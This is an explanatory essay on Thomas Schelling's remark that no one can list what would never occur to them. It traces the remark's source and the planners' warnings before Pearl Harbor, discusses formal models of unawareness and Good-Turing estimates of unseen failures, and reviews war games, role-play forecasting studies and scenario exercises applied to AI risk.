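# Schelling's remark that no one can list what would never occur to them, and its use in thinking about AI risk

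## What Schelling wrote, and where

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who worked on bargaining, deterrence and nuclear strategy and shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics. One of his best-known lines is that no one, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. Writers on war games quote it to explain why governments should play them. The same idea underlies a good deal of writing about artificial intelligence, where the worry is that a system could fail in a way its developers never considered.

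The remark comes from "The Role of War Games and Exercises", Schelling's chapter in *Managing Nuclear Operations*, edited by Ashton Carter, John Steinbruner and Charles Zraket. The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces the passage and cites it to pages 426–444 of the 1987 book. Schelling states what he calls "an impossibility theorem", that neither rigorous analysis nor heroic imagination enables a person "to draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". The sentence ends in an exclamation mark and no proof follows, so he probably meant the word "theorem" playfully. Schelling's own list of *Publications* (2004) dates the chapter to 1986, but later works that cite it, such as Lytwyn's *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, give 1987.

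Schelling makes the remark in a discussion of exercises, by which he means efforts to "think through critical details under hypothetical circumstances". The more uncertainty and surprise an exercise contains, and the more it challenges senior officials, the more likely people are to call it a game. He then gives reasons for using games in research. Games hold people's attention, so a player learns the streets of Berlin faster than someone poring over a map. They let officials try a policy that they do not yet want to propose in earnest. A player cast as a Russian leader or a terrorist can also mock his own government's policies with little consequence to himself.

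Schelling thinks all of this is important, but points out that none of it shows why ordinary analysis could not, in principle, reach the same results. The reason he gives in the remark is that an analyst working alone can examine only the possibilities that come to mind, whereas in a game somebody else is making moves too. Schelling was comparing two ways of studying a crisis and favouring games, and he did not argue that foresight is hopeless.

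Conversable Economist reads the remark more broadly, as a defence of structured economic analysis. Even a simple model of supply and demand, on this view, gives its user a list of reasons why a price might have changed, including some the user would otherwise have missed. That is a fair point about checklists and models, though a model covers only the categories that its builder thought to include. This reading is also hard to reconcile with the passage, in which Schelling says that games produce insights that analysis, reflection and discussion cannot.

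### The foreword to *Pearl Harbor*

People who quote the remark often leave out its source. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, for instance, says only that Schelling "once put it" that way, and drops a "the" from the wording. A reader could easily guess that the remark comes from a more famous text, Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter (1962), *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. Roberta Wohlstetter was a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US military. Her book examines why the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 surprised a government that was reading Japan's secret codes. The foreword, at most four pages long, is about surprise, as the remark seems to be. The business blog SKMurphy reprints long passages from it, but they make a different argument and do not include the remark.

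Schelling may have used the line before 1987. By then he had been defending crisis games, in which teams play governments and respond to each other's moves in an invented crisis, for more than twenty years. A Horse of Peas, in *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), describes how Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones argued over the method in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail in 1964. Levine republished the exchange as Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), *Crisis games 27 years later*. An early version of the remark would have suited Schelling's contribution, "Uninhibited Sales Pitch for Crisis Games", or his foreword to *Surprise Attack*, a study by the Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam of how victims fail to see an attack coming. The 1987 chapter is the safe citation for the sentence, but it doesn't prove when Schelling first thought of it.

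Schelling opens the foreword by calling Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary" blunder, and says it would be more reassuring if it had been an extraordinary one. He writes that the United States was alert in December 1941: "Rarely has a government been more expectant. We just expected wrong." He blames strategic analysis more than the warning system, because officials were so busy thinking through the obvious Japanese moves that they failed to hedge against the one Japan chose.

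Schelling argues that that move seemed so unlikely because planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that nobody has seriously examined looks strange, so people judge it improbable and therefore see no need to examine it. They reason in a circle without ever looking at evidence about the enemy.

He adds that the attack was a long shot for Japan, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the attack "hardly appears reckless". The chance of a raid was, in effect, the chance of war multiplied by the chance of a raid given war. The chance of war may have been small, but a commander whose job is to be ready for war has to plan on the chance of a raid given war, which was not small. Schelling also notes that the fleet at Hawaii had invited attack, since "a fine deterrent can make a superb target".

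From there he turns to organisations. Surprise, when it happens to a government, is "a complicated, diffuse, bureaucratic thing". Intelligence can be so sensitive that it never reaches the people who need it. An alarm may have gone off so often that someone has disconnected it. A watchman may keep quiet because he knows what will happen to him if he gets a superior out of bed. Midway through the list, Schelling writes that surprise also includes "the contingencies that occur to no one" and those that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. This is the sentence nearest to his later remark, though here the unthought-of possibility is only one item among many. Near the end of the list he allows for some real novelty on the enemy's part and some bad luck.

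Schelling concludes that the danger lies in "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few threats that are familiar but not necessarily likely. He thinks planners should allow for a wider range. But the planners whose views count also handle alliance diplomacy, bargaining between the armed services and appropriations hearings, all of which seem to require a focus on a few vivid, simple dangers. They are also very busy. Schelling calls this a "genuine dilemma of government" and offers no solution.

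Wohlstetter bases her own account on a distinction between signals and noise. A signal, as she defines it in a later paper that SKMurphy quotes, is a piece of evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention. Noise is the background of irrelevant or contradictory signs that point elsewhere, and in 1941 many of them pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. After the event, the noise fades from memory and the signals stand out, so the attack looks much easier to predict than it was. Her distinction concerns how people interpret evidence about possibilities, and it assumes they have some idea of what that evidence might point to.

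### A raid that planners had foreseen

The documents show clearly that an attack on Pearl Harbor had occurred to the people responsible for preventing it. As early as 1924, the American air-power advocate Billy Mitchell described in a 525-page report how an enemy might attack from the air Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. American Heritage's *Billy Mitchell's Prophecy* notes that much of his plan was needlessly elaborate because he did not account for the aircraft carrier, but judges the overall concept alarmingly accurate. The report then stayed in classified files for years.

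The warnings of 1941 were more accurate, and they came from people in charge. On 24 January Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, wrote to the Secretary of War that it was "easily possible" that a war with Japan would begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or the naval base at Pearl Harbor. His letter, which the online archive ibiblio reproduces as *Exhibit No. 40 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), was prompted partly by reports from abroad of successful bombing and torpedo-plane attacks on ships in their bases. The War Department's reply of 7 February, *Air Defense of Pearl Harbor, Hawaii* (1941), expressed "complete concurrence" about the urgency of preparing, and added that the army's Hawaiian Department was already the best equipped of its overseas commands.

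On 31 March 1941, eight months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who were responsible for air defence planning in Hawaii, produced an estimate of what the enemy might do. Under the heading of possible enemy action (text at ibiblio), they listed three things that might come before a declaration of war: a surprise submarine attack on ships in the operating area, a surprise attack on Oahu including the ships in Pearl Harbor, and a combination of the two. They judged an air attack "the most likely and dangerous form" and thought it would probably come from one or more carriers approaching to within about three hundred miles.

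General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had certainly thought of a raid on Hawaii before it happened. On 7 February 1941 he wrote to General Walter Short, the army commander there, naming sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine as "the real perils of the situation". His later testimony seems to conflict with this. He told the Army Pearl Harbor Board in October 1944 that, as far as he could recall, "we did not" anticipate an attack on Hawaii. The Board's report sets that answer beside the letter, in the chapter that ibiblio heads *Critical Period*. Marshall may well not have been expecting a raid by December, but that doesn't mean the idea had never occurred to him.

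Accounts differ on why the idea was no longer taken seriously. Knox flew to Hawaii after the attack, and his findings appear in the hearings of the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, as *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*. He reported that neither commander there had thought such a raid at all likely, because American naval strength in Hawaiian waters would put the attacking carriers in such danger. That military argument had some merit. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, gave a cruder explanation in private a few years later. In Dower and Hein (2010), *The Failure of Imagination*, the historian John Dower recounts how a lawyer asked Kimmel why he had left the fleet in harbour after a "war warning" from Washington ten days before the attack. Kimmel replied, with a racial insult, that he had never thought the Japanese could carry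 out such an attack so far from home.

Dower takes that answer as the most revealing evidence in the record, though he says that racism is only part of the story and that Americans also could not picture how desperate things looked from Tokyo. His title phrase, "failure of imagination", could mislead, because he reports that the US Navy had treated Japan as its main hypothetical enemy in the Pacific since 1905, and that officers at the Naval War College had tested the war plan against it at least 127 times. Americans could not imagine Japanese competence. Dower lists several capabilities that surprised them, including an air-launched torpedo with fins, developed at the last minute, that could run in shallow water and did much of the damage. The torpedo is perhaps the closest this case comes to a danger that was new to the defenders, though Knox's letter had mentioned torpedo planes.

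Northridge, in an essay for intelligence officers also titled *Pearl Harbor*, likewise blames a false picture of the Japanese, but he tells a story that complicates the matter. On the evening of 5 December 1941, an American professor with no military training and no access to secrets told an audience that Japan would probably attack that weekend, and that the attack would almost certainly include a naval raid on Hawaii. He based this on newspapers and his courses on Pacific politics. A military intelligence assessment from about the same time discussed fleet actions in the Pacific and cruisers raiding merchant ships off Panama, but did not mention Japanese surface ships approaching Hawaii.

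One successful forecast, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence that the attack was predictable, because many other people were making forecasts that week. The appreciation may have left out a raid on Hawaii because its drafters thought it too unlikely, or because it never occurred to them. An unknown unknown is a possibility that a particular person or group has not thought of, while a neglected contingency is one that someone has thought of but that planners dismiss or fail to prepare for. If the raid never occurred to the drafters, it was an unknown unknown for them, even though the government they worked for had the Martin-Bellinger estimate in its files. For the American government as a whole, Pearl Harbor was overwhelmingly a neglected contingency.

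The difference matters because the remedies are different. When the danger is already on paper, more brainstorming is nearly useless. In December 1941, Hawaii lacked someone with the duty to act on the March estimate, enough aircraft on long-range patrol, and commanders willing to devote effort to a threat they privately thought far-fetched. Schelling's foreword is largely about failures of this kind. His 1987 remark concerns a possibility that nobody in the room has raised, so no one can be assigned to deal with it. Such a group needs either a way to bring in ideas from outside or plans that will hold up against dangers it has not named. Schelling recommended games as a way to bring in outside ideas.

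### Rumsfeld's unknown unknowns

US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made the term "unknown unknowns" famous at a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002. Asked about evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he answered that there are things we know, things we know we do not know, and unknown unknowns, the things we do not know we do not know. Unknown unknowns closely fit Schelling's 1987 remark. Known unknowns are easy enough to list, since someone has already asked each question.

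In his memoir, *Known and Unknown* (2011), the Schelling text Rumsfeld cites is the foreword. He cites its second page in the notes to his *Author's Note*, and cites the foreword again in *The Agony of Surprise*, his chapter on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both men were warning officials against trusting their expectations, but Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" refers to possibilities that no one has conceived, while Schelling was writing about the attack on Pearl Harbor, a possibility that the navy, the army and the Hawaiian command had all described in writing.

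The attacks of 2001 are a more mixed case. SKMurphy recalls that in *Debt of Honor*, a thriller Tom Clancy published in 1994, a jumbo jet hits the Capitol in the closing pages, but a novel does not show that anyone responsible for air defence had considered the idea. Dower and Hein offer better evidence about the government. A National Intelligence Estimate of July 1995 predicted terrorist attacks in the United States but did not single out al-Qaeda. Five months before the 2001 attacks, Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, dismissed Osama bin Laden as "this little terrorist in Afghanistan". The day after the attacks, according to the White House adviser Richard Clarke, Wolfowitz still doubted that a group like al-Qaeda could have carried out such a complicated operation without a state's support.

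## Why the list cannot be written, and what that does not prove

Suppose a planner tries to list the things that would never occur to him. He has to think of a possibility to write it down, and once he has thought of it, it no longer belongs on the list. Every entry is therefore a mistake. He can avoid mistakes only by leaving the list blank, but a blank list is incomplete unless every possibility would eventually occur to him.

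The planner could cheat by having a computer print every English sentence of up to thirty words. Some of the sentences would describe things he would never have thought of, but he would not know which ones, and he would have to cross off each one once he had read and understood it. Schelling clearly meant a list whose author understands the entries.

The argument depends only on the meanings of the words, so no evidence could overturn it. It applies equally to lazy and brilliant analysts, and we can't learn anything from it about a particular planner or danger. Similarly, nobody can visit the places he will never visit. That is true of a man who has never left his village and of one who has been nearly everywhere, and it doesn't help either of them guess what he is missing.

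### Two readings of "never occur"

Taken literally, "never" covers a whole lifetime and every way a thought can arrive. This reading would ruin Schelling's case for games. If an opponent's move shows the planner a danger he had overlooked, the danger has occurred to him, so it was not on the list of things that would never occur to him. Anything on that list would stay hidden from him during the game too.

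Schelling must have meant things that would never occur to a person through his own reflection, because he was contrasting games with "analysis, reflection, and discussion" (quoted in Conversable Economist). On this reading, the person still cannot write the list, but someone else can add to what he knows.

The word "discussion" is a problem for Schelling, because a colleague is also another mind and may well mention a danger that would never have occurred to the planner. The remark shows that the planner needs some source of ideas other than himself, but not that the source has to be a game, since a conversation, a book or a checklist might do. Schelling needs a separate argument for preferring games, based on what opponents do that colleagues don't.

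Planners also work to deadlines. A danger that a planner has missed by the deadline might have occurred to him a month later, or it might never have occurred to him, however long he had. Extra time helps only with the first kind, and at the deadline he cannot tell which kind he has missed.

### Unawareness in formal models

Economists had a related difficulty modeling unawareness, which means not having thought of a possibility. It differs from uncertainty, since someone who is unsure whether it will rain has thought about rain. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know that the regulations will stop him. They say it would be absurd to add that he knows he doesn't know this.

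The usual model of knowledge in economics starts with a set of states, each of them a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, so that "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. A person knows an event if it holds in every state he considers possible. Dekel and his co-authors ask how unawareness would have to behave in such a model, and propose three axioms:

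- *Plausibility.* If a person is unaware of an event, he does not know that it is true, and he does not know that he does not know it.
- *KU introspection.* A person never knows, of a specific event, that he is unaware of it.
- *AU introspection.* If a person is unaware of an event, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

KU introspection is very close to Schelling's remark. A person who correctly wrote down an event as one he was unaware of would violate this axiom. But the axiom is an assumption in the paper, and the surprising result is that the three axioms together rule out unawareness in the standard model.

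To prove this, suppose that in some state a person is unaware of an event E. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of a second event, "I am unaware of E". Plausibility then implies that he does not know that he does not know this second event. But by KU introspection, he does not know the second event in any state. "He does not know that he is unaware of E" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the same event as a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't". So in the original state, he fails to know something that is true in every state.

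Standard models rule out unawareness because they assume that people know all tautologies, an assumption logicians call necessitation. Dekel and his co-authors try weaker assumptions. If they assume only that people know whatever follows from what they know, anyone unaware of one event knows nothing at all. If they assume only that people know the obvious tautologies about any event they are aware of, anyone unaware of one event is unaware of every event.

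They trace the problem to the model's states, which serve both as the economist's descriptions of how the world might be and as the descriptions that the person in the model is supposed to have in his head. If he is unaware of something, his descriptions should leave it out. Their paper sketches a model with extra, subjective states in which a proposition can be neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) later presented a more general model that allows real unawareness among several people at once.

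Not everyone accepts that the standard model must be abandoned. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, agree that the proof is valid but deny that it supports the title of the 1998 paper. The proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state. But the case for the axioms covers only the situations the economist wants to describe, and some states are in a model only to represent what a person mistakenly considers possible. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which the axioms hold at the state that matters and the person there is unaware of something. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, disputes a different premise, arguing that unawareness itself violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model.

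Schelling's argument does not depend on who wins this dispute about how to build models. A distinction Fritz and Lederman draw between three meanings of "aware" is more useful for reading him. A person may be attending to something, may have the concepts needed to think of it, or may be able to work through a sentence about it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory doesn't attend to the dog's having done nothing in the night, but he understands it at once when Holmes points it out. Someone who has no concept of a computer cannot attend to falling computer prices however hard he tries.

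"Occur to" can cover both failing to think of something you know and not knowing it at all. Gregory needs only a hint, but the other man has to learn something first. People can also stop paying attention to something they still know, which may be what happened to General Marshall between February and December 1941.

### Knowing that something is missing

Someone may know that there is a possibility they haven't thought of without being able to name it. A general might have excellent evidence that his rival has such a plan, for example if he sees troop movements that fit none of the plans he can think of. He could even write "my rival's secret plan" on a list. The phrase would refer to the plan, but he still wouldn't know whether to guard the bridge or the harbour.

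Dekel and his co-authors allow for this kind of knowledge. Under their axiom, a person cannot know which event he is unaware of, but they say he may well know that there is one. Their formal language cannot express that second claim. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, make it expressible by adding the phrase "there is something" to a logic of knowledge and awareness. In one of their examples, a family doctor refers a patient to a cancer specialist because he knows the specialist is aware of things that could help the patient and that he himself is unaware of. He is unlikely to know which things, since he would then be aware of them.

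The doctor can know that there is something he is unaware of without there being any particular thing that he knows he is unaware of. In every situation he considers possible, the specialist is aware of something the doctor has missed, but it need not be the same thing each time. Schelling's remark rules out the doctor identifying a particular thing he is unaware of, but not his knowing that there is one.

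The flaw in this first logic was that a person always knew whether he was missing something. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, fix this by letting the vocabulary differ from one possible world to another. A person can then consider it possible that he has all the words and also possible that he lacks some. The missing items appear as labels he does not understand, but he can still learn things about them, such as that a colleague knows the thing a label stands for to be true. As he learns more, an unknown unknown can gradually become an ordinary open question, and he may eventually be able to describe the thing to other people, who then coin a name for it.

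### What the remark does not show

Schelling's remark does not show that there are many unlisted possibilities, since it holds equally for a planner who has missed one thing or a thousand. It also gives no reason to think the unlisted possibilities are likely. A possibility may have occurred to no one because it is so far-fetched.

The things that would never occur to a planner are not necessarily harmful. They include pleasant surprises and a vast number of trivialities, and the plan his rival is hiding may be a poor one. The planner needs evidence about the world, such as a history of nasty surprises in similar cases, to get from "there are things I have not thought of" to "I am in danger."

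No one can list what would never occur to him, but somebody else may be able to write a good part of that list. The easiest mistake is to assume that nobody can. Two people may each think of exactly what the other would miss. The December 1941 intelligence assessment, for instance, lacked a possibility that its drafters could have found in the Martin-Bellinger estimate. A group faces Schelling's difficulty only with possibilities that would occur to none of its members, and a newcomer may think of some of those.

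### Estimating the weight of what is missing

Even without such a list, a record of past events can sometimes be used to estimate how likely the next event is to be of an unfamiliar kind. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn and estimating the chance that the next one has a colour not yet seen. The obvious method, taking each colour's share of the draws as its probability, gives unseen colours a probability of zero.

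The classic answer is the Good-Turing estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited the central formula to Alan Turing. Good writes about sampling animals, but mentions accident-proneness as another use. If a random sample contains N animals, and n₁ species appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately n₁/N.

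Suppose an investigator has a record of 100 incidents, and 12 of them are of kinds that appear only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 12 percent. This estimate comes from taking each incident out of the record in turn and checking whether the other 99 include one of the same kind. For 12 of the incidents they don't, so, judging by the record, an incident from this source is unlike all the others about 12 percent of the time.

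If a kind of incident has probability p, the chance that it is absent from the first N − 1 incidents and appears as the Nth is p(1 − p)^(N−1). Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the Nth incident is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once among N incidents is N times that sum, so dividing the observed number, n₁, by N gives the right answer on average, whatever the individual probabilities are. The estimate can still be wrong in a single case, and Good warns that the method works better the larger n₁ is. With 12 such kinds, an error of several percentage points would not be surprising.

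The 12 percent refers to kinds missing from the record, which someone may still have thought of. The Pearl Harbor raid would have counted as new, although planners had foreseen it. For an investigator who has read the whole record, the figure is best taken as a rough upper limit on the chance of a kind he has never thought of. It also doesn't measure damage, so the new kinds may all be trivial, or one of them may be worse than everything on record.

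Software testers already use the Good-Turing estimate. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program receives huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until something breaks. If no error has appeared after a given number of inputs, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that one remains undiscovered. The bound covers only errors that the fuzzer's inputs could trigger.

The estimate also depends on what the investigator counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the estimate to machine-learning systems, treats this choice as a key step. Sorting the 100 incidents so finely that no two are alike gives an estimate of 100 percent, while putting them all under "something went wrong" gives zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) counts a failure as new if its description is not similar enough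 to that of any earlier failure. The paper's upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure remains valid under this rule, and testers can check it at any point without invalidating it. A stricter or looser standard of similarity would still change what counts as an unseen failure.

Above all, the estimate needs a stable source. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states the usual assumption, that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. *Just Wing It* (2024) examines the case where each observation tends to repeat the previous one. Repeats leave few kinds that appear only once, so the estimate is too low, in some cases no matter how long the record grows. A fault that recurs every day until someone repairs it would produce such repeats in an incident log.

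A new technology can break the assumption in several ways at once. Its makers change the product and its users find new things to do with it, so last year's incidents arose under conditions that no longer hold. When a company lets its chatbot send email and spend money, it allows failures that could not have appeared in the earlier record. Repairs also distort the estimate. If engineers permanently fix every kind of failure among the 100 incidents, there will be fewer incidents in future, but the next one is certain to be of a new kind, even though the estimate from the record was 12 percent.

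An opponent can break it on purpose. Balls are drawn from an urn at random, but an enemy who has studied a country's defences may choose an attack because it has never happened before.

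## How games, opponents and scenario writers lengthen the list

In the 1964 RAND exchange that Levine and colleagues republished, Schelling defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision. Neither can see the other's planning, has all of its information or can tell directly what it has decided. Members of a single team share their plans, so they cannot bluff or misread one another as rivals do.

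Schelling compared this to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The artist put the face there and cannot stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to somebody else to learn how hard it is to find. Governments have the same trouble with signals. In the 1987 chapter, which Conversable Economist quotes, Schelling says the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 was a way of conveying Kennedy's intentions to Khrushchev, and he thinks even the choice between "blockade" and "quarantine" mattered. The people who chose the word knew what they meant by it, which made them poor judges of how Soviet leaders would read it.

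Suppose one team in a game sends warships towards a disputed island to protect its fishing boats. The other team sees the ships but not the orders. It has an hour to respond, takes the ships for an invasion fleet and mines the harbour. The first team had not planned for a mined harbour, but now has to deal with one and cannot dismiss it as unlikely. In the debrief, both teams reveal their orders and find out where the misreading began. Nobody had to be unusually imaginative, because the second team only pursued its own aims with the information it had.

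Jones (1985) explains in *On Free-Form Gaming* that people call such exercises crisis games because they typically deal with an intense, urgent confrontation. The Cold War suited them well because, as A Horse of Peas points out, two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, so the organisers could make the moves for all the other countries.

Players thought games were good at revealing options they had not anticipated. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, questioned players from nine games held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 1958. Of 148 players, 82 replied. On a scale from 0 (valueless) to 6 (uniquely valuable), they gave games 4.2 for discovering unanticipated policy alternatives, the highest score among ten uses in research and planning. Predicting how other countries would react to American moves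 scored 3.4, tied for last.

The centre that ran the games collected these opinions from people who had agreed to play. Barringer and Whaley also concluded that players mostly became more aware of things they already knew and learned little that was new. If they are right, much of what a game adds to a player's list is what the player already knew but had forgotten.

### Levine's objections

Robert Levine, Schelling's main critic in the 1964 exchange, feared that playing a scenario would make it seem more likely than it was. Players live through only one possible future, so a story that the organisers chose for being plausible can come to feel probable. He also complained of "ersatz history", because the scenario departs from real events, and "ersatz people", because the players are unlike the leaders they represent. Finally, he warned that somebody would probably read a game's result as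 a confirmed policy conclusion if it could be read that way.

William Jones defended the invented history, saying that organisers could write a useful scenario set three or four years ahead by starting from the day's newspapers and adding only future equipment. The Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, for example, would probably still exist in 1970. He thought such games were an imperfect way to plan future forces, but better than some others, such as "re-fighting the last war".

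This is a reasonable defence, but players in a game that starts from the newspapers look for new moves in existing conflicts, so they are less likely to turn up a danger that has no history yet. Starting further from the present is difficult too. About a fifth of the MIT players complained that it was hard to grasp a scenario set several years ahead, and Barringer and Whaley found that players in an unfamiliar world tended to fall back on their assumptions about the real one.

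The MIT survey also offers a small test of Levine's fear about probability. The researchers asked respondents which policy or outcome was most likely in each of fourteen situations from past games. People who had played the game in question answered much like those who had not, so playing a scenario does not seem to have fixed its outcome in their minds. Barringer and Whaley took this as evidence that games do not narrow a player's range of choice. The result also gives little evidence that games widen that range, and because respondents chose from a list, they had no chance to show that they could think of other options.

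Levine's complaint about ersatz people is harder to answer. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both ran early political-military games in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The two groups differed in both their training and how they ran their games, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Either way, planners who had seen only one of the games would have come away with very different ideas of nuclear war depending on which one it was. RAND knew that design could matter. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), published in the year of the Levine exchange, drew on three gaming experiments to discuss how a game's structure affects players' decisions.

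Other games gave more consistent results. War on the Rocks describes a series about Vietnam whose findings stayed much the same even as the players, the design and the political situation changed. In the first, played in 1962, the team opposing the United States said it aimed to win even if that took years, while the American side seemed to be trying not to lose. The lesson was that American troops, once sent, "will be there for some time". When the United States sent combat troops in 1965, it neglected a contingency the game had already raised, a long war.

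### Does acting out a conflict improve forecasts?

Levine did not want officials to treat game results as evidence. Whether the results deserve any weight depends partly on how often role-players reach the decision that real people reached. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested this in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He used six conflicts that had already ended, including a nurses' strike and a pay dispute in American football. He chose obscure conflicts or disguised them so that participants would not recognise them.

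For the nurses' dispute, five people played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each read a description of their role and then of the dispute, put on a name badge and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. At the end the group matched its decision to one on a list. Other participants read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely. A group of game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, did the same.

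Green and the marketing scholar J. Scott Armstrong extended the comparison in later papers. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), they asked specialists, such as industrial relations experts, to forecast eight conflicts unaided. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting* (2004), Green added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, in case the earlier choice had put them at a disadvantage. In *Role thinking* (2009), Green and Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting anything out.

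| Percentage of forecasts correct | Green (2002) | Green and Armstrong (2004) | Green (2004) | Green and Armstrong (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conflicts | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Guessing at random | 27 | 28 | – | 28 |
| Non-experts, unaided | 28 | 29 | 32 | – |
| Experts, unaided | – | 32 | – | – |
| Game theorists | 37 | – | 31 | – |
| Imagining the other side's role | – | – | – | 31–33 |
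| Acting out the roles in a group | 64 | – | 62 | 60 |

Experts did barely better than chance, and those with at least five years' experience did slightly worse than those with less. The role-players were mostly students with no special knowledge of the dispute. Their biggest lead over unaided judgement was on a manufacturer's proposal for a new arrangement with retailers, where 75 percent of the role-plays reached the real decision and only 5 percent of non-experts picked it.

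The result for imagined roles supports Schelling's remark most strongly. One person thinking through both sides did about as badly as one person guessing, while several people who each took one side were right about 60 percent of the time. Interaction contributed something that careful thought alone did not. The four studies reuse the same conflicts and some of the same forecasts, so they are not independent confirmations. They also cover only a handful of disputes, nearly all about money or work.

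Green and Armstrong's studies have a larger gap as evidence on the impossibility argument. Every participant chose from a short list of possible decisions, three to six in the expert study, so all of them had seen the right answer. Those who got it wrong had judged it less likely than another option. The studies are therefore good evidence that role-play helps with neglected contingencies, but they provide no evidence about unknown unknowns. Green says he did not set out to study whether the methods generate strategic ideas.

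Green gives one example of a game whose players found its result hard to believe. When New Zealand was breaking up its state electricity monopoly, the company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival generators in simulated trading sessions. The executives behaved so differently in the game from how they expected the market to behave that they ignored the result. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and that ignoring it had hurt the company.

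### Playing out the future of AI

Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox brought the method to artificial intelligence. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) describes a game they had run at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. Players act as governments, companies, armies or campaign groups, and try to bring about a world that suits their role. A game has four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. In each turn, players negotiate, take some actions in private and others in public, and hear from a facilitator how the world has changed.

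The designers wanted improbable moves as well as sensible ones, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10 percent chance of happening. After the last turn, the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and the players discuss what surprised them and which outcomes they disagree with. In the early games the facilitator decided what each action led to, so without this discussion, a facilitator's mistaken idea about AI could have shaped the whole story unnoticed.

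In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with 17.1 percent unemployment, a population kept mostly content by a universal basic income, and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars. Newspaper sources reported that someone had built artificial general intelligence, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent. Across the early games, players also dealt with espionage, the poaching of researchers, secret projects, religion and new social movements. These subjects were familiar from policy debates, and a list of them cannot show which were new to the players who raised them.

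The early games varied so much that Avin and colleagues had trouble finding patterns. They then built a more structured version for eight players, who lead the American and Chinese governments and two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Research follows a fixed tree of technologies. Each government or company has limited talent to assign to research projects, and dice rolls determine whether a project succeeds. Talent is deliberately scarce because competition pushes players towards more creative solutions.

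In the first rounds of this version, most players had some idea of what an American president can do, but often knew much less about what the head of an AI laboratory does. The number of options could also overwhelm them as more AI capabilities became available. Both problems can stop a game from producing ideas. A player who does not understand a role will probably make obvious moves in it. Players also cannot research a technology that the designers left off the tree.

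### Scenarios written by one group and priced by another

A game shows that something could happen, but not how likely it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose having one group write catastrophe scenarios and another estimate their likelihood and cost. They borrow the idea from terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an invented car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the hour, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Nothing like it had ever happened, but insurers could work out which properties and workers they covered in the affected area.

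Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into events that have been observed, events that someone has imagined, and events that only God knows, a category they name with a Latin phrase. When someone comes up with a new scenario, the event moves from the third group to the second, and if it happens, it moves to the first. Events never move back in their model because they assume that nobody forgets a scenario once it is on record. The fate of Billy Mitchell's report on Hawaii shows that this is a strong assumption.

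Each round of the process goes as follows:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI.
2. A separate community of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures into a single estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and starts again.

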